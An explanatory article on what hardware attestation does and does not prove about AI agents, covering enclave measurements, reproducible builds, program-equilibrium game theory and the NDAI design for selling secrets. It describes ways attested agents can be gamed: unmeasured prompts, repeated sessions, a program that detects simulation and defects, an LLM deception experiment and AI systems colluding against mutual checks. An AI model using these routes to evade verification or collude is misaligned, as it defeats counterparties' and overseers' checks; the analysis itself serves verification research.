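# What Attested Code Guarantees About How an AI Agent Will Behave

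## What a code hash and an attestation prove

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence about the software it is running. As a program loads, the processor or its firmware computes a short fingerprint of the code, and later signs a statement containing that fingerprint. The distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. Phones running WhatsApp make this check before sending messages to Meta's servers for an AI summary.

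Engineers have started to apply the procedure to AI agents as well, which are programs that take actions on somebody's behalf and usually rely on a large language model. Suppose two firms let their agents bargain with each other. The firm an agent bargains for is its principal, and the other side is the counterparty. The agent's operator runs it and supplies its configuration, prompt and data, and is often the principal itself. Each firm would like to know how the counterparty's agent will behave, but attestation shows only which program that agent's operator started. How much this reveals about the agent's behavior depends on details that are easiest to follow in a very small deal.

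### A sale at the midpoint

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for an item that costs the seller 60. The two agree on a protocol for their agents. Each agent submits its principal's limit once, the buyer's as a bid b and the seller's as an ask a. If b ≥ a, they trade at the midpoint, p = (a + b)/2. Otherwise there is no deal. If both agents submit the true limits, the price is 80 and each side gains 20.

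Both sides have a reason to cheat. If the buyer's agent bids 70, the price falls to 65, and the buyer gains 35 while the seller gains only 5. A seller who asks 90 against an honest bid raises the price to 95. If both do this, the bid of 70 is below the ask of 90, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 40.

Each side wants some assurance about the other's agent. The buyer publishes the source code of a tiny agent that reads a limit, sends that number as its bid, and stops. The buyer then offers to prove that it is running this program.

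### From a file to a signed statement

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. In AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud enclaves, a sample program called hello-world has a hash of 96 hexadecimal digits beginning 7fb5c55b. Changing a single bit of the code changes the hash completely, according to a guide from Anjuna, a vendor of enclave software. The buyer therefore cannot add a line that bids 70 percent of the limit and still keep the published hash. However, the new hash doesn't show how much the program changed, because correcting a typo in an error message alters the hash as completely as adding the dishonest line does.

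The hash alone gives the seller little assurance, because the buyer could run one program and send the hash of another. Some component outside the buyer's control has to compute the hash.

Chip makers supply that component along with the enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area where a program runs shielded from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such systems fare in practice, describes a trust model that treats the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) as hostile. The user has to trust only the processor, its firmware and the code inside the enclave. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own hypervisor does the isolating and measuring, so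 the user is trusting the cloud provider. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for its agents, which ran on Nitro Enclaves.

When the program loads, the hardware records a hash of its initial code and configuration, called the measurement. The code it covers is the attested program. A measurement can consist of several values. Nitro records six: one covers the whole image file, one the Linux kernel, one the applications, and three identify the host machine, the account role assigned to it, and the image's signing certificate. If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, the values in the signed statement are zeros, so they don't match the expected ones.

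The attestation is a signed document that contains the measurement. Gonzalez describes each field of one in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*. Besides the measurements, the document contains a timestamp, a certificate for the signing key, and three optional fields of up to 1 KiB each, which the program inside the enclave can fill with a public key, a nonce, and arbitrary data.

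The nonce is an unpredictable number that prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save a genuine attestation on Monday and present it again on Friday while running different software. The verifier sends the nonce first, and the signed document must contain it, which shows that the hardware signed after the nonce was sent. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's summary service before launch and found no nonce in the attestations. As its report *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains, an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its attestation and keys and presented them from a fake server indefinitely. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the document.

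The seller can verify a signature from a chip it has never seen by following a chain of certificates. The signing key has a certificate signed by another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the manufacturer (or, for Nitro, Amazon) publishes. The seller needs to hold only the root in advance.

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence using the manufacturer's endorsement and a set of reference values, which are the measurements it will accept. A relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. In the sale, the buyer's enclave is the attester and the seller is the relying party. The seller can also act as the verifier or leave that to a service,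 which it then has to trust too. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other system. Attestation gives the seller evidence about the enclave's trustworthiness, but the seller still has to decide whether to trust it.

The seller's agent must also give the buyer the same proof, but the two programs can't simply contain each other's expected hashes. Writing the seller's hash into the buyer's code changes the buyer's hash, which changes the seller's code, and so on without end. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) solves this with the technique used in programs that print their own source. Each agent carries enough data to reconstruct the other's source and computes the expected hash from it at runtime. A cruder solution is to run the same program on both sides, with a parameter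 that selects the role of buyer or seller, so that each copy can expect the other's measurement to match its own.

### Four checks, and what each one rests on

The seller now has a document in hand. It checks the signature, the chain of certificates and the nonce. If they are in order, a genuine enclave produced the document recently. That inference rests on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe and on the chip having kept its own, since anyone who extracts a signing key can forge attestations for any program at all. It also rests on the details of the check. WhatsApp's system, before the audit, read the firmware's security patch level from the firmware's own report, and compromised firmware could simply have reported a newer one. (Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish mathematically that a computation was done correctly, would need no trusted chip, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted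 Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges them still too costly for models with tens of billions of parameters.)

Next the seller compares the measurement with the expected hash. What a match proves depends on where the expected hash came from. If the buyer supplied it a minute earlier, a match shows only that the buyer's code is consistent with the buyer's own claim. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), WhatsApp's client looks up the expected hash in a ledger that a third party keeps, so at least the operator doesn't control the answer.

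Even an independent hash identifies only a compiled program, but people read source code. To connect the two, the seller needs a reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party using the same source, build environment and instructions gets a bit-by-bit identical result. The seller compiles the buyer's published source, hashes the result, and checks that the hash matches the measurement.

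In practice this link is usually missing. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 enclave deployments, drawn from a public list of SGX projects and from the Azure and Google cloud marketplaces. They could not try to reproduce 88 of them, because the developers had not published both the source and a reference to compare with. Of the other 27, they reproduced the measurement for ten, and for three of those they needed non-public information from the developers. Some of the causes were mundane, such as timestamps in the compiled file. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said that they did not prioritize reproducibility or did not consider it at all. A project needed only one commit since January 2020 to count as live, provided nobody had archived it or marked it unfit for production, so the figure of 91 percent not reproducible may overstate the problem among serious deployments. But Meta is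 a serious deployer, and Trail of Bits reports that full reproducibility remained difficult there too.

An alternative is to compile the program inside a second enclave, which then signs a statement that this source produced this binary. *Kettle* (2026) explains that nobody then has to repeat the program's build, but everyone has to trust the hardware for the build as well. Somebody must also know the build enclave's own measurement in advance, and in *Kettle* the verifier gets it by rebuilding that enclave's image from public source. A reproducible build is therefore still needed, but only for that image.

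Last, someone has to have read the source, because a program with a back door can be hashed and attested like any other. Wilde and colleagues sensibly suggest that a few skilled people could read and rebuild the code and publish the hashes they accept, though most relying parties would then be trusting those reviewers. Where the operator keeps the source private, *Attestable Audit* (2026) offers a certificate that ties a hash of the source to the measurement without disclosing the source. The seller then depends entirely on whoever certified the program's properties. The midpoint agent is easy to check, since anyone who can program can read its source in a few minutes.

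### Tying an output to the program

So far the seller knows that an honest program is running in some enclave. It has also received a message reading "bid: 100", but it has no evidence yet that the program sent it.

The attestation's free data field connects the output to the attested program. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, a program f takes a public input x and a secret input s and produces an output r = f(x, s). In the sale, x could be the rules of the deal and a session number, s is the limit that the buyer's operator typed in, and r is the bid. The program then computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation from the hardware that contains the measurement m and d. The seller, who has x and r, recomputes the hash and compares it with d. If someone changed the bid from 100 to 70 on its way out of the enclave, the two values differ, and if they changed d as well, the signature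 fails.

The hardware signs whatever bytes the program passes to it and does not check that d is a hash of anything. The seller can conclude that r came from f only because the source shows that f computes r and then hashes it, and because software outside the enclave cannot request an attestation in the enclave's name. This inference, too, therefore depends on somebody having read the code. If a badly written program accepted a ready-made d from its operator, it would pass every check above, but the attestation would prove nothing about the output.

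Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the pattern on a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores measurements and signs them. Sokolov included a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a fresh nonce in the signed statement, and stored a stand-in for the model's hash in one of the registers. The checking program accepted the untampered case, flagged a swapped model, refused an old statement under a new nonce, and rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine signature. Because the hardware was emulated and the record was synthetic, the test shows that the parts work together but not how a real chip holds up under attack.

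### Five claims

It is easy to slide from "the attestation is valid" to "the agent will act as agreed". Five separate claims lie along the way:

1. Loaded code: the operator loaded the program with this hash.
2. Unaltered run: that program then ran without anyone modifying it.
3. Output origin: this particular output came from that run.
4. Behaviour on every input: the program acts acceptably whatever it receives.
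5. No other channel: the counterparty has no other agent, and no other route, by which to affect the deal.

Attestation bears on the first three claims. The measurement directly supports the claim about which code was loaded. For the claim that the program ran unaltered, the seller relies on the enclave to keep other software out of the program's memory. The seller also relies on the program not to bring in other code itself, because the hash stays the same even if the attested program downloads and executes a file. The signed d supports the claim about the output's origin.

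Establishing how code behaves on every input takes reading, testing or proof. A reader of the midpoint agent's code can see that it sends whatever limit it receives, and the attestation extends that conclusion to the buyer's machine. This guarantee is mostly lost when the agent contains a language model, because nobody can read a model's weights and say what it will do with an arbitrary message. The same weights can also give different outputs on the same input. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for AI systems that score grant applications, likewise writes that it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". A reader can still check the wrapper, the ordinary code around a model that decides what goes in, what comes out and which actions are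 allowed. For example, a wrapper that blocks every bid above 100 will do so whatever the model writes.

Inspecting the code will not reveal that a buyer can get around the midpoint rule through channels outside the program, such as repeated runs. The program submits its limit once per run, and Nitro enclaves have no persistent storage, so a restarted copy has no record of the earlier bid. If the seller's agent accepts new sessions, the buyer's operator can start one copy with a limit of 50, the next with 51, and so on until a trade goes through at 60. The price is then 60, and the buyer takes the entire gain of 40. Each copy ran the published program, and each attestation was valid. Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that agents are easy to clone and that only tying an instance to particular hardware can make it unique. Even that would not stop a buyer who has two machines or who phones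 the seller's sales department during the negotiation.

### What the measurement leaves out

A valid measurement covers what the hardware hashed, and in most deployments that is less than what determines the agent's conduct.

An attestation can miss configuration that changes what the system does. WhatsApp's system loaded files containing environment variables after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have set the LD_PRELOAD variable to make the system load their own code at startup, and the attestation would have remained valid while that code copied out every message. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the attached hardware to the operating system, so a false entry could have given a fake device access to the enclave's memory. Trail of Bits found these two flaws among 28 issues. Meta fixed both before launch by restricting what the variables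 may contain and checking the tables as the machine boots. Both flaws were ordinary, and the auditors expect other deployments to repeat them.

An attestation of an agent's code may not cover the model the agent uses. Jin and colleagues ran their agent's code in an enclave but called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The attested code fixes which service the agent contacts and how, and can confirm that the service is genuine, but the measurement does not cover the service's responses. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust those responses. The same applies to web searches and any other external tool. An operator can instead run the weights inside the enclave and include them in the measurement, as Bicakci's design does for the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. Sokolov notes that many deployments today do not do this.

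The measurement also describes the program only as it was at launch. Birkholz and colleagues concede that an attester's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that a nonce only shortens the time in which such a change could go undetected. Some hardware can record later changes. Intel's TDX, for example, has five measurement registers, four of which can be updated while the machine runs. These registers help if the attested program records everything it loads in them, which a reader again has to confirm from the source.

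In a negotiation, the most important gap in the attestation is what the operator supplies after launch. For an agent with a language model, this includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's role and aims. Jin and colleagues load the developer's whole agent after the measurement so that the developer can keep it secret. For the midpoint agent, the operator supplies only one number, the buyer's limit. If the buyer's operator types 70 when the true limit is 100, the program bids 70 and the trade happens at 65. All four checks pass, and the output did come from the published code. If the buyer also put a hash of the typed number into the attestation, the seller would know that nobody had altered the 70 afterwards. The seller would still not know about the 100, because the buyer never entered it into the machine.

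## Programs that read each other's code before they act

The seller in the midpoint sale could verify the buyer's program but not the number typed into it. Game theorists have studied a simpler case, in which each player submits a complete program and nobody types in anything. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses a move. This field, called open-source game theory, shows what the players could achieve if attestation covered everything that determines an agent's behavior.

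The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gains 1 and reduces the other player's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

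When programs read each other's code, a player who switches programs can also change what the opponent's program does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Let U(p, q) be the payoff to a player who submits p against q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U(p, q) ≥ U(p′, q) for every program p′ and U(q, p) ≥ U(q′, p) for every program q′.

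### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program that escapes the dilemma cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to papers by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who switches to any other program earns at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects.

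Tennenholtz generalized this into a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by each following some strategy, possibly a random one. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff (1 in this Prisoner's Dilemma), which is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff.

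The theorem allows many outcomes besides fair cooperation. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, and each defects against any program other than the one it expects. The first gets an average payoff of 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. A player who switches programs gets at most 1, so this unequal outcome is also an equilibrium.

The two programs in that deal differ, and each has to recognize the other, but they can't simply contain each other's hashes. Imamura's construction solves this, as does running the same program on both sides with a role parameter. The parties can also keep the hashes outside both programs. Each agent then contains only a key for checking signatures, and somebody publishes a signed list of accepted hashes after the agents are compiled. WhatsApp's client checks a third party's ledger in much the same way. However, whoever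 keeps the list could add a program that cheats, so the parties have to trust the keeper as well as the code.

Exact comparison is also brittle. Critch points out that two otherwise identical programs defect against each other if one has an added comment, as do two programs that implement the same rule in C++ and Python. Comparing measurements has the same weakness, since even a different timestamp in the compiled file changes the hash.

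### Cooperating on a proof

A sturdier program bases its choice on what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all possible proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that no opponent can exploit DupocBot. In a sound proof system every provable statement is true, so DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

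Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. The natural guess is that both searches run out and both copies defect, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, all got this wrong at first.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why DupocBot cooperates with its copy. Let p be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove "if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p is true", because DupocBot cooperates if it finds such a proof. Löb's theorem, which has no limit on proof length, states that a system of arithmetic that proves "if p is provable, then p" also proves p.

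The proof uses a self-referential sentence s, "if s is provable, then p is true", which logicians know how to construct. Suppose s is provable. The system can then also prove that s is provable, by checking the proof, and from these two facts it derives p. So p is provable, and by the conditional p is true. This shows that if s is provable, then p is true, which is s itself. So s is provable, and p follows. Critch tracked the lengths of the proofs and showed that for large k the argument fits within the limit. Bárász and colleagues had proved the unlimited version in 2014, for idealized agents with infinite computing resources.

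Critch's result covers any two agents for which a proof of the other's cooperation is enough to make them cooperate, whatever language they are written in. This is a large improvement on comparing texts, but reading such programs can still mislead. Two copies of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot looks like the more trusting of the two designs. The proof is the same argument with the two moves exchanged.

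*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetry argument to settle the previously open question of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of equal length. A program and its swapped version therefore always make opposite moves against each other, so one of the two bots cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because no opponent can exploit it. So DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0, for every k.

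Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted core checks each step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of those lines, but this doesn't affect the results' validity because the core accepts only valid proofs. Two pairings in their main library of eight programs are still unresolved because they depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail.

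DupocBot is unlikely to be used for negotiation as it stands. Critch and colleagues have their agents search for proofs by trying character strings in alphabetical order, and mention a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, as comfortably enough to prove that a program which always defects will defect. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical and prove the outcomes mathematically instead of running the programs. Better search methods would help with small programs. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Attestable audits, which tie a model's hash to its test results, have the same limit.

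### Cooperating on a simulation

An agent can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's program. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot to solve this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

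Two such programs still simulate each other in a chain, but the chain ends at each link with probability ε, so at ε = 0.1 it averages ten links. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies the one it simulates, so both players always cooperate and earn 2 each.

Now suppose a player always defects against this program. With probability ε the program cooperates outright and the defector gets 3. With probability 1 − ε it simulates the defector, sees a defection and defects too, and the defector gets 1. On average the defector earns

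3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is less than 2 as long as ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.1, for example, defecting earns 1.2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A player who cooperates with probability q, independently in each run, earns 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε) on average. For ε below 1/2, this rises steadily with q until it reaches 2 at q = 1. (Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 because the payoffs there are different.)

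Simulation needs no proofs and works on programs that nobody can interpret. Oesterheld shows that, with suitable settings, the simulating program, DupocBot and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, while the copy-checker defects against all of them. Two firms could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and still cooperate.

Deals with more than two parties are harder. As Cooper and colleagues explain, a program that simulates two opponents starts on average 2 − 2ε new simulations for each one it runs, and for small ε the process may never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. This recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They also prove that without the shared sequence, simulation alone can't achieve every equilibrium the theorem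 allows.

A more serious problem for real agents is that the derivation assumes the opponent can't tell a simulation from the actual game. A program that could tell would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the actual game, and earn 3. An agent in an enclave may well be able to tell, because it can request an attestation and check whether the measurement is its own. The wrapper would have to keep that information, along with the clock and the network, away from the part of the agent that chooses the move.

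### When each side sees only part of the other

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, list three obstacles to full transparency: it is rare in practice; it creates many equilibria, some of them bad; and it would require one of two neural networks to take as input another at least as large as itself. They instead ask what players can achieve if each agent sees only a noisy, single-number measure of how different the two agents are.

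In the paper's simplest example, each player picks a threshold for its agent. The agent sees a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is at or below its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other agent 90 percent, because the gap raises the number both agents see. With the payoffs above, the player who lowered its threshold still averages exactly 2, so it gains nothing. In experiments with trained neural networks, agents that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection. Agents that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partly cooperative equilibria.

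Duclaux and colleagues varied the amount of information directly, using their library of eight simple programs and slightly different payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 and −1 otherwise). With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups: one in which the players always cooperate, one in which they always defect, and a single equilibrium in between, in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation.

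Under partial transparency, each program receives a set of probabilities over the eight possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the opponents it would normally cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, so a higher α means more caution. The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. The experiments covered 101 values of t, nine values of α, and two kinds of signal, one that confuses programs with similar behavior and one that confuses programs with similar code.

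Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) increased. With the behavioral signal and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. At α = 0.5 the threshold is only 0.14 for the behavioral signal and 0.07 for the code signal, while at α = 1 both signals require complete transparency. Every population below the threshold ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges at low transparency where populations cycled. These thresholds come from a library of eight toy programs and would presumably change with a different library. Cooperation is also riskier than under full transparency, because a version of DupocBot that acts on probabilities can misjudge its opponent and lose.

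Duclaux and colleagues don't think the extra cooperation is always good. Some safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion.

### Language models as readers

Programs that analyze arbitrary opponents have a poor record. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models offer a way around this problem because they can read code that nobody has prepared for formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

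Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models read strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop the models from relying on names, they removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

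Newer models would probably score higher. But the question covered only ten rounds against one harmless opponent, so it was easy compared with what a negotiator needs to know. The programs also weren't written to fool the reader, as a counterparty's might be.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception in a second experiment. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to mislead opponents through their code when that helped. They did not substantially outscore their opponents, which is mildly reassuring, but both sides used the same model, and a stronger deceiver could do better.

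In Glass, players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, sees the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tournaments) reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's implies. Among nine strategies, the best was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. Like DupocBot's rule, the winning rule is circular when it meets its own copy, but the model judged that the two copies would share.

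This makes cooperation robust to rewording, which the copy-checker did not do. But DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation came from proof, and a model's judgment can be wrong. Glass reports that demanding rules sometimes misfired against cooperative opponents. A neutral model also carried out every strategy as written, whereas a firm's agent would interpret its own instructions, possibly under a prompt that the other side never saw.

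### Where attested agents depart from the theory

The hidden prompt matters more than any misreading. In the theory, a program's only inputs are the opponent's code and perhaps some random numbers. An attested agent also receives a prompt, data and messages, and the measurement doesn't cover most of these. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues fits this case closely. They call a player's deviations undetectable if the player can always get whatever move it wants from its program without changing anything the opponent observes. If both players can do this, the pure equilibria (those without random choice between programs) have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The result is the same if only one player can do this, because that player defects in every pure equilibrium and the other's best response is to defect too.

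An operator who can turn cooperation into defection by editing an unmeasured prompt can make undetectable deviations. By this theorem, attesting the agent's code then does nothing to make cooperation an equilibrium in a single game, even if the counterparty checks the hash. The operator can prevent this by putting the rule that chooses the move in the measured code, for instance in the wrapper, where no prompt can override it. The midpoint sale does this for the bidding rule but not for the limit, which the buyer used to cheat.

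Real agents also need a rule for programs that fail to finish. Most of the theory restricts the players to programs that always halt against each other. Oesterheld suggests instead assigning a default move, such as defection, to a program that never halts. A negotiation protocol can do the same with a deadline, provided both sides agree beforehand on what happens when it passes. Otherwise an agent can stall until the other side's alternatives are gone.

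The theory also assumes that the programs' moves determine the whole outcome. Critch's analysis holds only if the payoffs in the table include all the consequences of each move, such as effects on reputation. If a buyer can also phone the sales department or start a second agent, the buyer has options that the table leaves out, and an equilibrium of the game in the table may not be an equilibrium of the larger game.

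Even if all these conditions held, the players might not cooperate. Suppose both submit a program that always defects. No program earns more than 1 against it, so neither player gains by switching, and mutual defection is a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium at every level of transparency. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the parties still have to agree on which programs to run.

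### Attacks on commitment devices in use

A commitment device binds a player to a course of action in a way others can rely on. A program is one if its owner can't replace it after the other side has read it. The NDAI design for negotiating over a secret uses an enclave as a commitment device for a single deal. Blockchains have provided such devices for years through smart contracts, which are programs that a network of computers executes as written. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) use that experience to ask how AI agents' commitments would fare when people can make real money by attacking them.

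Many of the attacks come from whoever handles the committed program and leave the program itself unchanged. On a blockchain, a block producer decides the order in which users' transactions run. The producer can see a pending trade, simulate its effect, and insert another trade just before it (frontrunning) or just after it (backrunning). With frontrunning, the user's transaction still executes as written, but at a worse price. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who has seen all the bids can add a fake one to raise the price. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefited from simulating each other, but in these cases only the intermediary can simulate.

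Intermediaries can also lie about what an agent is running. Firms may not want to show each other their agents' parameters, so they ask a mediator to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues note that the mediator can then take a bribe to misreport the parameters, at little risk because no single agent can prove the fraud. Attestation counters this attack fairly directly by replacing the mediator's word with a hardware signature, but the firms must then trust the chip maker instead.

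Other attacks work even when everyone's code is genuine. An agent can flood the network so that the mediator never receives its rivals' commitments. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, agents that could propose contracts learned to keep nearly all the gains from cooperation, an outcome much like the lopsided equilibria that the folk theorem permits. Systems that detect and fine cheating afterwards fail when a single violation earns more than the fine, and one exploit of such an imbalance caused a loss of $20 million.

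False reporting is the attack closest to the midpoint sale. Sun and colleagues note that users often misreport inputs to a mediator, or even to their own agents, because the committed program will act on whatever it receives.

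## NDAI: negotiating over a secret inside an enclave

The seller in the midpoint sale could let the buyer inspect the item before they settled on a price, but someone selling information can't safely do this. An investor has little reason to pay for an invention before reading its description, and can use the invention without paying after reading it. This is the disclosure problem, which economists trace to papers by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

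An inventor can stay silent and forgo the investment, or disclose the idea and rely on the law. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the inventor finds out that somebody used the idea, can prove it, and can afford to sue. In *Markets for Acquisitions on Digital Platforms*, Gius, Kapacinskaite and Mare (2026) studied NDAs on a large platform where owners sell their businesses. Sellers who used NDAs were less likely to sell, but got higher prices when they did. Better businesses used NDAs more often, so part of the higher price may reflect the quality of the business rather than the NDA.

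*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace that avoids the problem by having language-model agents do the buying. They read the information on offer, judge whether it is worth the price, and forget whatever they don't buy. In a real marketplace, sellers would have to trust the operator to delete the unsold information from the agents' memory. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) move the agents into an enclave, so the seller can check which program does the deleting. The name combines NDA and AI.

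### From the secret to the payment

Their mechanism has five steps:

1. The seller learns the value ω of its secret, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The buyer doesn't know ω.
2. Each side decides whether to delegate the deal to an agent in the enclave. If either refuses, there is no sale and the seller keeps the secret.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent the secret, or as much of it as the hardware can protect.
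4. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent. They bargain over a price, and each then signals "accept" or "exit".
5. If both accept, the program releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the program deletes the session and stops.

The seller has to check the attestation before step 3, as in the midpoint sale. The seller's software can then encrypt the secret with the public key in the signed document, so that only the attested program can read it.

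To predict the price, Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. Let α be the fraction of the value that the seller keeps without a deal, for instance by developing the invention alone. At a price P, the seller gains P − αω compared with having no deal, and the buyer gains ω − P. These gains add up to (1 − α)ω whatever the price is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gains (1 − α)ω/2, and the price is

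P = αω + (1 − α)ω/2 = θω, where θ = (1 + α)/2.

If a secret is worth 0.5 and α is 0.4, the seller would make 0.2 from it without a buyer. In the enclave, θ is 0.7, so the buyer pays 0.35 and keeps 0.15. The seller is also better off by 0.15. Without the enclave, the seller would show nothing because the buyer would take the secret for free, and neither would gain the extra 0.3.

If the secret is worth more than the hardware can protect, the seller discloses only part of it. Suppose the limit is 0.3. The agents trade that part for 0.21. The seller makes another 0.08 from the part it kept, for a total of 0.29, which is less than 0.35 but still more than 0.2. The calculation requires a secret that can be divided into parts of any size, so it suits a database better than a single idea.

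### What the release rule enforces

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) presents the enclave program as a six-line function that runs the negotiation and returns the contract if there is a deal and nothing otherwise. A seller who can read code can check this rule in a minute, and the attestation shows that the enclave is running it.

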